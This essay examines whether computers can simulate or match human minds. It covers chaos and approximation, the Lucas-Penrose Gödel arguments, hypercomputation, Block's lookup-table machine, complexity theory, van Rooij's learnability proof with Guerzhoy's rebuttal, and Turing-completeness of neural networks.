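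Randomness in the brain need not prevent a computer from simulating it. If a synapse passes on a signal 30% of the time, a program with a source of random numbers can do the same. The program won't pass on the same signals as the real synapse, but it will have the same probabilities. Even an ordinary Turing machine can calculate the probability of each outcome, provided that some program can compute the probabilities for the individual parts.

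The physical laws also have to be computable, at least approximately. The mathematical physicist John Baez, commenting on *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, listed several reasons why a Turing machine can't simulate a brain exactly. But he also mentioned that he had proved, as an undergraduate, that the basic equation of quantum mechanics is computable for charged particles, so a Turing machine can approximate its solutions. A brain consists largely of electrons and atomic nuclei, which are charged particles, so this is much more relevant evidence than Turing's results about what a clerk can compute. The evidence is incomplete because the equation leaves out some physics, such as light. Simulating a brain in that much detail would also take far too much computation to be practical, but that doesn't settle whether it is possible in principle.

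Baez added that a brain is part of a body, which is part of a world. For a simulated woman to take part in a dinner conversation, the program must either receive what the other guests say or simulate them too.

This case makes it likely that a computer can simulate a mind, but doesn't prove it. Copeland argues in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that nothing now known rules out a brain that computes more than any Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no effective method can calculate. The question is open, but the evidence favors simulation. Neuroscientists already use computer models to study the brain, and no one has found a brain process that such models couldn't in principle approximate. Arguments from Gödel's theorem are the best-known attempt to show that such a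 process must exist.

### Chaos and breakfast

A small error can also grow if the system is chaotic, as the brain may be. Two almost identical states of a chaotic system soon become very different, which is why nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

Suppose a simulation begins with an error of one part in a trillion, or $10^{-12}$, and that the error grows *e*-fold, or about 2.718 times, every 10 milliseconds. After *t* milliseconds the error is

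$$10^{-12}\times e^{t/10}.$$

It reaches 1, meaning that it is as large as the quantity itself, when

$$t=10\times\ln\left(10^{12}\right)\approx 276.$$

| Time (milliseconds) | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000001 |
| 69 | 0.000000001 |
| 138 | 0.000001 |
| 207 | 0.001 |
| 276 | 1 |

The simulation would lose track of the real brain after just over a quarter of a second. Each additional correct digit at the start would extend this by only 23 milliseconds, so following the brain for an hour would take about 156,000 correct digits. These figures are invented, and real brains may amplify errors more slowly or suppress many of them, as von Neumann thought organisms did with faults in their parts.

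Piccinini concludes that a computer can approximate a chaotic system only for a relatively short time before its results diverge from the system's observed behavior. This is true of forecasts based on measurements, because nobody could measure a brain to 156,000 digits, and the smallest outside disturbance would change most of those digits anyway. But it doesn't make the system's behavior uncomputable, because a Turing machine can calculate with numbers that long.

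A simulation may not need to follow the exact path of the mind it simulates. If a woman chooses toast on about 70% of mornings and porridge on the rest, her simulation might have porridge on a day when she has toast. Her friends wouldn't conclude that the simulation had got her wrong, since a slight difference in the motion of molecules might have led her to choose porridge too. They would have better reason to think so if it chose porridge every day, or forgot that she is allergic to strawberries. A good simulation would behave as she might behave, with the right probabilities, even though its choices would soon diverge from hers.

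Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. A psychologist who wants to know how such a person reacts to stress could learn a lot from the simulation. A lawyer who wants to know how the woman will vote on a jury next spring might learn only that she is more likely to convict than acquit. If any approximation counted, even a program that always prints "asleep" would count as a simulation of most people, because it is correct about them for a third of the day. Piccinini rightly points out that the claim that a computer can simulate everything would then be trivial.

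Testing the looser standard would also be hard, because the woman lives through each Tuesday only once. Her friends could compare hundreds of her choices with hundreds of the simulation's, but they couldn't check the probability of a decision she makes only once. Even if the simulation passed every test, whether it had a mind would still be a separate question.

### What each thesis would imply

| Thesis | What it would imply about simulating cognition | Standing |
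|---|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis: a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by an effective method | A computer can reproduce the results of rote calculation, but nothing follows about the rest of cognition | Widely accepted |
| Modest physical thesis, close to Gandy's Thesis M: machines compute only Turing-computable functions | If the brain computes, a Turing machine can compute the same functions | Open, but plausible for machines that people can build |
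| Gandy's result for step-by-step machines without randomness | A Turing machine can simulate the brain if the brain satisfies Gandy's principles | Proved for machines that satisfy them, but the brain may not |
| Bold physical thesis: all physical systems produce only Turing-computable functions | A Turing machine can compute exactly what any brain does | False if nature is truly random, and hard even to state for continuous quantities |
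| Deutsch's principle: a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system | A universal quantum computer could simulate a brain perfectly | Unproved, and false for Turing machines if physical states are continuous |
| Deutsch-Wolfram thesis: a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | A computer can simulate a brain as accurately as we like, if we know its starting state well enough | Open, with randomness a point of dispute |
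| Total thesis: a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of any physical system's behavior | A computer could also work out what a brain would never do | False for an ideal computer with endless memory, but open for realistic systems |
| Computationalism: computations in the brain explain mental capacities | A computer can reproduce those capacities if the computations are Turing-computable | A hypothesis for neuroscience and psychology to test |
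| Good-enough simulation: a computer with random numbers can match a person's likely behavior | A simulation could act as that person might, without following her exact path | Likely on present evidence, but nobody has done it |

An AGI doesn't have to simulate a human being. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without simulating him. Even if brains did something that no Turing machine can approximate, a computer might still do the jobs people do by other means.

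A good enough simulation of a person would count as an AGI under some definitions, but not under those that require more than any one person can do.

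## Arguments that human thought goes beyond computation

If people could do even one thing that no computer can do, no computer could simulate them completely. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that recognizing the truth of certain sentences of arithmetic was such a thing. His argument depends on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer could check every proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For every formal system there is a program that prints all its theorems one after another, and every program that prints theorems has a matching formal system. Any limit on what formal systems can prove therefore also limits what such programs can print.

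According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some truth of arithmetic unproved. Gödel gave each sentence and each proof a code number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, often called G, that is true if and only if the system cannot prove G. If the system did prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists. That would amount to proving G false, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

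The system can do most of this reasoning itself, since it can prove "If this system is consistent, then G is true." But Gödel's second theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot go on to prove G.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, and it can produce only that system's theorems.
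2. If the machine is consistent, there is a true sentence, its own G, that it cannot produce.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. She can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so her mind is not that machine.

The same reasoning applies to any machine, so Lucas concluded that no mind is a machine. An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would create a different machine with a new G. Even a machine that added such sentences forever would have to generate them by some finite rule, so a mathematician could apply Gödel's method to the enlarged system. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds a sentence that it cannot prove.

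Lucas accepted that machines might be much better than people at most of arithmetic, so the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 don't refute him. But they make it harder to believe that mathematical insight in general is beyond machines.

Turing had considered this kind of argument in 1950. He replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who outwits one machine has won only a "petty triumph", since another machine might know the answer. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, and that a single difference is enough to settle that question. He was right, but human error is a more serious problem for his argument, because Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems and people who make errors may not be consistent.

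### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows that if the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before the paper appeared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

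It can be extremely hard to tell whether a formal system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of a system that adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no whole number has a certain property, which a computer can check for any given number. If some number did have the property, the ordinary axioms would be enough to prove it, and the enlarged system would contradict itself. The system is therefore consistent only if the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018, so mathematicians could not tell whether it was consistent just by looking at its axioms.

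In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967), Benacerraf imagines a machine called Maud. Maud can prove "If Maud is consistent, then G", but neither Lucas nor Maud can derive G from Maud's axioms. Lucas may be informally convinced that Maud is consistent, but Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from reaching the same conviction informally, as long as it doesn't count the conviction as one of its proofs.

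Lucas would also need to know Maud's program, because he can't construct G just by watching what Maud prints. Benacerraf concluded that he might be a Turing machine whose program was too complicated for him to discover. Lucas later replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the right sentence. Even with their help, he would have to know that the program was consistent before he could call the sentence true.

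Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove every sentence, including its own G, and Lucas's argument would not apply to it. Lucas answered that our contradictions are mistakes and that we give them up when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. People generally do behave this way, but correcting the errors we find doesn't guarantee that there are no others. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map had a flaw that nobody exposed until 1890. A realistic simulation of a mathematician would sometimes have to withdraw a theorem, and Putnam later pointed out that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that retract earlier conclusions.

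C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can assert this sentence without contradiction. A sentence about a particular person or machine can be a problem only for its subject. Whiteley's sentence is wordplay rather than arithmetic, but nobody would conclude from it that Lucas has a different kind of mind from the rest of us.

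### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems of arithmetic that the mind can never solve. These problems ask whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers. Both could be true.

The argument is about an idealized mathematician who has unlimited time and never makes a mistake. Suppose some machine can prove exactly what she can. Everything she proves is true, so the machine is consistent, and its Gödel sentence G is true but the machine can't prove it. She therefore can't prove G either, and she can't disprove it because it is true. This means she can never determine whether G is true.

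Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't think that he or anyone else had proved this. He pointed out that if the mind were a machine, it could not fully understand its own workings, and people might mistake this inability for boundless mental power.

Koellner shows that Gödel's caution was justified. He states explicit principles for truth, for proof within a formal system and for what an idealized mathematician can prove, and he makes the principles about the mathematician very generous to Lucas. Gödel's disjunction follows from these principles. But William Reinhardt proved that they are consistent with the idealized mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that they are consistent even with the mind *knowing* that it is a machine. The principles only rule out the mind knowing which machine it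 is. A lottery official can likewise know that someone bought the winning ticket without knowing who. Lucas would need another assumption to reach his conclusion.

The idealization also makes the debate less relevant to real people. Koellner's idealized mathematician knows every truth of pure logic, although most of these contain more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles. A real mathematician proves a finite number of theorems before she dies, and some program could print exactly those. Lucas replied that the question is what she *could* do, not what she happens to do. This is reasonable up to a point, since she could have worked on other problems, but it is hard to know what evidence we could use to judge the powers of someone who never tires, dies or makes a mistake.

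### Penrose's second argument

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the debate with two books. His first argument was that mathematicians do not use any procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it never gives a false result. Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, accepted this conclusion under certain reasonable assumptions, but denied that it showed human thought goes beyond computation. He imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book that might prove everything an idealized mathematician could, yet be too complicated for anyone to tell whether it was sound.

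Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument, which avoids this objection. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sets it out in simplified form:

1. Suppose I know that my reasoning is equivalent to a formal system F.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. I also know that a larger system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is sound.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
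4. F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I am equivalent to F together with the knowledge that I am F, so I can know only what F′ can prove.

The last three steps contradict each other, so Penrose rejects the assumption that a formal system captures his reasoning. He infers that F is sound from his own soundness, without needing to inspect F. Chalmers points out that the argument would strictly show only that I can't *know* that I am F. Even that would be surprising, because it would mean that neuroscientists could never discover which system a person was.

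Chalmers thinks the real culprit is the claim to know one's own soundness, which leads to a contradiction even without any supposition about machines. Consider the following sentence, which can be called H:

> I am not mathematically certain of H.

H is the sentence "I am not certain of H." If I were certain of H, then H would be false, and I would be certain of something false. Suppose I am also certain that I am sound, meaning that I am never certain of anything false. Then I am certain that I am not certain of H. Since that is what H states, I am certain of H, and H is false. Chalmers's formal version assumes only that the reasoner can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and recognize its own certainties. A person who has no program would reach the same contradiction, so it is not evidence that human thought goes beyond computation.

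Penrose distinguishes mistakes that mathematicians later correct from results they consider "unassailable". This may answer objections based on errors like Kempe's, but it doesn't help with H, which concerns only what I am certain of. The better conclusion is that we may be sound but cannot be certain of it. Krajewski (2020) also accepts that Gödel's theorems prevent us from proving our own consistency, but rejects Lucas's and Penrose's arguments.

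Penrose's argument raises a related problem about truth, because H resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". Stewart Shapiro argued in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003) that the reasoning seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on truth either invalidate the reasoning or require assumptions that Penrose's opponents can reject. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner examined the argument in a system that handles such sentences consistently. In that system, the argument is invalid, and neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted.

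*Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022) is more sympathetic, and uses the same system to argue that any formalism matching the mind would miss at least one truth known to people. But that truth isn't a sentence of arithmetic, so a machine could still prove everything the idealized mathematician proves about numbers.

### Machines that compute more than Turing machines

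Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the mind could still be another kind of machine. Copeland points out that a mechanist, who explains the mind by the workings of its parts, need not believe that the brain is a Turing machine or that a Turing machine could simulate it. One alternative is that the brain is an O-machine, a Turing machine with an added oracle, which Turing described in 1938.

An O-machine checks whether a program will ever stop by writing the question on its tape between two marker symbols and entering a special state. The oracle then puts the machine into one of two other states, one meaning yes and the other no, and the machine continues with its ordinary rules. Copeland notes that Searle's Chinese room argument would not apply to O-machines, because the argument requires Searle to be able to carry out the program by hand, and nobody can do the oracle's step with pencil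 and paper.

Penrose thinks his argument works equally well against O-machines, and against more powerful machines whose oracles answer questions about O-machines. He found this alarming, because it seems to require physical laws that go beyond every machine in an endless series of increasingly powerful ones. He suggested that the laws might be uncomputable in a way that no oracle machine matches, but didn't explain how. An argument that rules out so many kinds of mechanism gives us more reason to doubt its premises than to expect such physics.

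An oracle would need some physical process whose results follow an uncomputable pattern, and a way to read those results reliably. Nobody knows of such a process. If someone did find a device that seemed to work, no finite series of tests could confirm that it was an oracle. Even if it correctly answered a million questions about whether programs halt, an ordinary computer with those answers stored in a table could do the same. The answers would also be hard to check, since a program classified as running forever might stop next year.

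Another proposal involves neural networks with infinitely precise weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that an idealized network can compute only what a Turing machine can if its weights are ordinary fractions, but can compute more if its weights are arbitrary real numbers. For example, the digits of a single weight could record which programs stop.

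This proposal requires unlimited physical precision. Suppose a circuit stores the weight as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt, with random noise of about 0.1 millivolts. The noise would hide everything after roughly the thirteenth binary digit, so the circuit could answer questions about only about thirteen programs. Better engineering would add only finitely many digits. Measurements also could not confirm that the weight was uncomputable, because any finite string of digits is also the beginning of a computable number.

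The logician Martin Davis objected that such networks produce uncomputable results only because someone has put uncomputable numbers into them. His objection also applies to Copeland's example of an ordinary Turing machine that adds two uncomputable numbers whose endless digits are already on its tape, since any uncomputability in the sum comes from those numbers and not from the addition. Davis thought hypercomputation was not a real subject of study. That seems too sweeping as a judgment about mathematics, since logicians learn a good deal by comparing the powers of different oracles, but it is hard to fault at present as a judgment about machines that anyone could build.

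Davis's complaint about inputs doesn't apply to designs that use exotic spacetimes. According to general relativity, two clocks that take different paths can measure very different amounts of time. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed leaving a computer in orbit around a huge rotating black hole while its user falls in. In the idealized equations, she reaches a point inside after a finite time on her watch, while the computer outside runs for an infinite time. The computer sends her a signal if its program stops, so if she has received nothing by that point, the program never stops.

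This design needs an endless future, a computer with unlimited memory and energy that never breaks down, and a black hole whose interior matches the idealized equations. Physicists have good reasons to doubt that the interior of a real black hole would be stable enough. If the user received no signal, she could never be sure what that meant, because the computer might have failed after a trillion years. She also couldn't return to tell anyone the answer.

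The lack of conclusive tests does not make hypercomputers impossible. Scientists often accept laws that go beyond their data, and a well-supported theory of physics might one day imply that a particular device is an oracle. But no accepted theory implies this now, and nothing that people are known to do requires an oracle in the brain.

### Undecidability and the simulated universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument to argue that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system with finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. Some truths expressible in the theory will then be unprovable in it, and they suggest that these correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes. Citing Lucas and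 Penrose, they conclude that a complete account of reality needs "non-algorithmic understanding", so any simulation would leave something out because it would follow an algorithm. *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024) had used a related theorem about truth to argue that this understanding operates in a "Platonic realm".

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about their consequences. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but any laptop can compute the next step. Simulating a universe would likewise only require computing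 each state from the previous one.

This reply exposes the main gap in the argument. Faizal and colleagues cite real results, such as a proof that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But that proof concerns idealized materials of unlimited size, and a simulation of a finite block of metal would not have to answer the general question. They also add to physics a notion of truth that, by their definition, no algorithm can capture. A simulation's inability to reproduce the result follows from that definition, just as a network's uncomputable answers can follow from its uncomputable weights.

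Redden wrongly gives the Church-Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown that hypercomputers are physically realizable. The thesis is about rote human calculation and doesn't rule out building such a machine. His main point doesn't depend on this claim. To show that the universe can't be a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to find a physical process whose next step no computer could calculate, even approximately, and unprovable sentences aren't evidence that such a process exists.

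## What is computable and what is feasible

The Church-Turing thesis sets no limit on time or memory. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and unlimited time, so mathematicians call a function computable even if working out one value would take longer than the universe will last. A proof that a computer can simulate a mind would therefore not show whether anyone could build or run the simulation.

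### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Its builders have written out all the sensible conversations in advance. When the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, even though its replies were as good as a person's.

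The number of possible conversations of 1,000 characters, using 30 different symbols, is

$$30^{1000}\approx 10^{1477}.$$

Most strings of 1,000 characters, the length of a long paragraph, are nonsense, so the builders could leave them out. But even if only two symbols made sense at each point, about $10^{301}$ conversations would remain, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

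The table is still finite, so a Turing machine could compute its replies. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that people usually decide quickly that they are talking to someone with a mind, and generously allows $10^{20}$ bits for the whole exchange. A table covering every exchange of that length would be finite too, so there is a program that replies exactly as a given person would. Anyone who thinks a computer could never pass for a person in conversation therefore has to argue about the resources needed to run or find such a program. Perhaps every such program is impossibly large or slow, or perhaps a small, fast one exists but nobody could ever find it.

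Penrose knew that a computer could contain a ready-made list of answers, but he replied that the list would be right only by an absurdly improbable accident, without any understanding. Aaronson objects that Penrose had promised a task that people can do and computers can't, but was now asking what goes on inside the computer. Penrose could have claimed that any program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Brains would then be impossible to simulate in practice, although their behavior would be computable. Nobody has compelling evidence for this claim, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it soon even if it is true.

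The size of the table also matters to Searle's Chinese room argument. Some of his critics suspect that people find the room obviously mindless because they picture something like Block's machine. A program small enough to run on a real computer could not store all its replies and would have to work them out, presumably with concepts, memory and some ability to reason. Aaronson finds this objection interesting but is reluctant to say that a program has a mind *because* it is efficient. We can infer something from a program's efficiency about how it gets its answers. Chalmers and Tononi disagree on the further question of whether a process of that kind involves any experience.

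### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by hand takes about *n*² steps, for example. Checking every combination of true and false for *n* statements takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential. The table shows how long each method would take on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

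| Size of problem (*n*) | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Theorists generally call polynomial-time methods efficient and exponential-time ones inefficient. By this rule, a method that takes $n^{10000}$ steps is efficient and one that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps is inefficient, although when *n* is 1,000 the first needs $10^{30000}$ steps and the second needs about one. Such methods rarely come up in practice.

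The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. For example, checking a completed Sudoku is quick, but filling in a very large one may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists this belief as unproven.

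Gödel raised essentially this question in a 1956 letter to von Neumann. No program can determine for every formula whether it is provable, but a program can determine whether a formula has a proof of at most *n* symbols by checking every string up to that length. Gödel asked whether a machine could do this in about *n* or *n*² steps. If so, he wrote, it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 do not show that such a machine is possible, because they are proofs of particular theorems, and Gödel's machine would have to detect a proof of at most *n* symbols whenever one exists.

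NP-hardness is about the worst cases. A general method for solving Sudokus of any size may be impractically slow on some of them, but people still solve the ones in newspapers.

### The extended thesis and quantum computers

The extended Church-Turing thesis adds a claim about speed. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's version, if any device can compute a function in *T*(*n*) steps, a Turing machine can compute it in at most *T*(*n*) raised to some fixed power. A Turing machine might take a million steps to do what the device does in a thousand, but never exponentially more. A second version makes a similar claim about other reasonable models of computation, but allows the Turing machine to toss coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both versions are hypotheses about the physical world, so neither follows from what Church and Turing argued in 1936.

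Quantum computers are the main reason to doubt the extended thesis. Peter Shor's method would let a large quantum computer factor an *n*-digit number in polynomial time, and no known method lets an ordinary computer do so. If such quantum computers are physically possible and ordinary computers cannot factor in polynomial time, the extended thesis is false. The original thesis would be unaffected, because a Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can, though perhaps exponentially more slowly.

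If thinking depended on large-scale quantum computation in the brain, an ordinary computer might be able to simulate a mind in principle but not in practice, and engineers would then need a quantum computer. But people are very bad at factoring large numbers, the best-known task at which quantum computers should excel, so nothing in our abilities suggests that the brain works this way.

### Brains have limits too

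A brain has a limited number of cells and often has to respond within a second. According to the tractable cognition thesis, the functions it computes must therefore be tractable, meaning that a system with limited resources can compute them in a reasonable time. Psychologists can use this thesis to reject theories, such as a theory that people with several errands always find the shortest route. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general, and twenty errands can be done in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, so people almost certainly can't always find it.

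*Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) examines the common defense that people only behave *as if* they had performed the difficult calculation. This defense doesn't help if the theory's predictions are exactly right. A shopper who found the shortest route every time, by whatever means, would have a fast method for an NP-hard problem. If she only finds a fairly short route, the theory should describe that easier task.

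The thesis also depends on what "tractable" means. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued in 2008 that polynomial time is too strict a requirement, because exponential growth in the number of steps does little harm if it depends only on a quantity that stays small. For example, a method that takes $2^k\times n$ steps takes 32,000 when *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 5.

### A proof about learning to be human

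A program that runs quickly may still be very hard to find. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is true of human-like AI. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that human thought is computation and that a suitable program exists, but claims to prove that no one can feasibly obtain it by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item in her data pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviors that would be human-like in situation *s*. She needs a reasonable chance of finding a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

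$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\geq\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n).$$

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like, and ε is the margin by which *A* must do better. The margin can be small and may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. If two of ten possible behaviors are human-like, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, and 21% might be enough.

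Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem "AI-by-Learning". To show that it is intractable, they use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. It supplies random strings, each with the label 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which. The proof goes as follows:

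1. Suppose some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors".
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If the program correctly predicts about 600 of 1,000 new labels, for example, the answer is almost certainly "perfect", because guessing by coin flip would hardly ever get more than 560 right. The learning method would therefore give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Under standard assumptions there is no fast solution, so no such learning method exists.

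Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They expect it to make exponentially many errors. They also argue that engineers couldn't feasibly build a mind piece by piece, because that would be a feasible way to build the whole, which they have already ruled out.

### Human behavior is not arbitrary

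In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy finds the error in the second step. The method was supposed to learn human behavior, but the proof uses arbitrary strings and labels. A method might learn very well from human data and fail completely on arbitrary data. The proof only rules out a fast method that learns from *every* source of data that a fast program could generate. Computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, and nobody expects a learning method to handle all of them.

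Guerzhoy shows that if the proof worked, the same steps would also prove that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, which programs learned to do in 2012. Photographs would take the place of "situations" in the proof, and labels for what they contain would take the place of "behaviors". The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

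Real data are easier because they have structure. Chess players make legal moves, and neighboring points in a photograph tend to have similar colors. Engineers also choose learning methods with a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to favor some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same small features, such as edges, all over a picture. They could not predict the output of a good cipher.

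A defender of the proof could reply that human behavior includes ciphers, since people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps. If the data omit both the steps and the secret key, no learner can predict the message, but a human colleague couldn't either, and we wouldn't consider that failure a sign of low intelligence.

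Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable. He later argued from evolution that if no feasible physical process could produce beings who use language, the existence of people would be an almost unbelievable stroke of luck. This is a reason to think that some feasible process leads to minds like ours, but evolution did not use examples of human behavior, so the process may be nothing like training a language model.

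A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions and how the computing resources these need grow without limit. The objection closely fits Dr. Ingenia's case. A theorem about growth doesn't establish whether the difficulty starts with conversations of ten words or ten million, so it can't support a forecast about the next few decades.

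The AI systems of 2026 are also evidence against the forecast. Van Rooij and colleagues write that real AIs fail to meet even their theorem's low standard of beating random choice. But language models often reply with something a person would say, which a random string of 100 letters almost never is. The researchers also wrote that performance "cannot scale up". Since then, METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can finish have risen from well under an hour to about a working week. This evidence doesn't refute the theorem, which is about all possible data and situations of unlimited complexity.

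An AGI doesn't have to imitate people, and developers can train one by rewarding good results as well as by showing it what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn psychologists not to treat a convincing chatbot as a theory of human thought. Searle's example of the word processor and the typewriter shows that this warning holds even without the theorem.

### What "Turing-complete" means for a neural network

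A type of neural network is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some network of that type does the same work. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this in 1992 for networks whose weights are ordinary fractions and whose output feeds back into them. The main difficulty is to store an endless tape in a fixed number of units, and they solved it by packing many symbols into one number. Here is a simple way to do so. Start with *x* = 0. To add a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1, replace *x* with

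$$\frac{x}{4}+\frac{2b+1}{4}.$$

Adding a 1 gives 3/4, and then adding a 0 gives 7/16. The latest bit is 1 if *x* is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below, so for 7/16 it is 0. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 removes that bit and brings back 3/4. Two such numbers can hold the tape to the left and right of the square that the machine is scanning.

Each stored bit takes up two binary digits of *x*, so a number with 32 binary digits has room for only 16 stored bits. The proof needs numbers of unlimited precision and unlimited time. In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved a similar result for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, under the same assumptions. No real network meets these conditions. Laptops don't have unlimited memory either, but this is seldom a problem because a program that runs out of room can often use more storage. A language model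 that can write notes and run programs can also store more information outside itself, much like a clerk with a supply of paper.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Siegelmann and Sontag chose their networks' weights by hand. Training starts with roughly random weights and gradually adjusts them to fit examples, and it may never reach the weights that the proof describes.

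Guerzhoy separates what a model can represent from what it can learn. A program that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words can't add whole numbers of arbitrary length, however long it trains, because no setting of its parameters would let it. A large neural network may have a setting that would work but fail to learn it. Many arguments against language models are about what they can learn, even though they sound like arguments about what they can represent. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A big enough network could probably contain such a model, so the issue is whether it can learn one from text, which experiments can settle but Turing-completeness can't.

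### The cost of simulating a brain

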